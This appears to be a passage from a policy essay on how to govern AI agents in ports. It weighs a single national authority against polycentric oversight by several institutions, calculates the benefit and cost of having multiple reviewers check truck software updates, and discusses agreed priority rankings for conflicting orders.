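Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a sovereign to whom everyone gives up some freedom. For ports, that might be a national agency that admits every agent, approves every update and can stop any machine. An injured worker would know which authority to turn to, and two authorities could never give a truck contradictory orders. But a single wrong decision would affect every port in the country, and the agency would have little control over a foreign haulier's software. It would also need enough staff to review updates every week.

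Baronchelli rejects the single sovereign. If nobody intervenes, he expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, which is not much better. He prefers to divide power among different institutions, as markets do. At the port, a registry could certify agents, the landlord could direct traffic, a competition authority could monitor the price of crane slots, and a court could award compensation.

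This is polycentric governance, in which several authorities have overlapping powers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) reports that Virgilio Almeida and two co-authors recommend it for AI agents. Yet their article in Tech Policy Press describes current AI governance as polycentric too, and calls it a weak patchwork without a centre or hierarchy. For polycentric governance to work, the authorities evidently also need to know which of them decides what.

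Overlap has a measurable benefit and a measurable cost. Suppose five authorities review each truck update, and each misses a dangerous one 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If each of the five reviewers also objects to 5% of safe updates and any objection blocks the release, they will hold up 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the safe updates, including some urgent repairs. If all five only read the truck maker's test report, their mistakes are not independent, and the chance of missing the danger may be close to 30% again. Two reviewers who run their own tests would have a 9% chance of both missing it.

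When different parties can give the same machines conflicting orders, they need to agree in advance whose orders take priority. For example, an ambulance may have to get through the yard while the port's stop signal is holding every truck in place. If the police want the trucks to move and the landlord wants them to stay, the trucks' software has to contain a ranking that both accepted beforehand. The drone companies in Texas have a similar arrangement, in which they run their network by agreement but the FAA keeps authority over the airspace.
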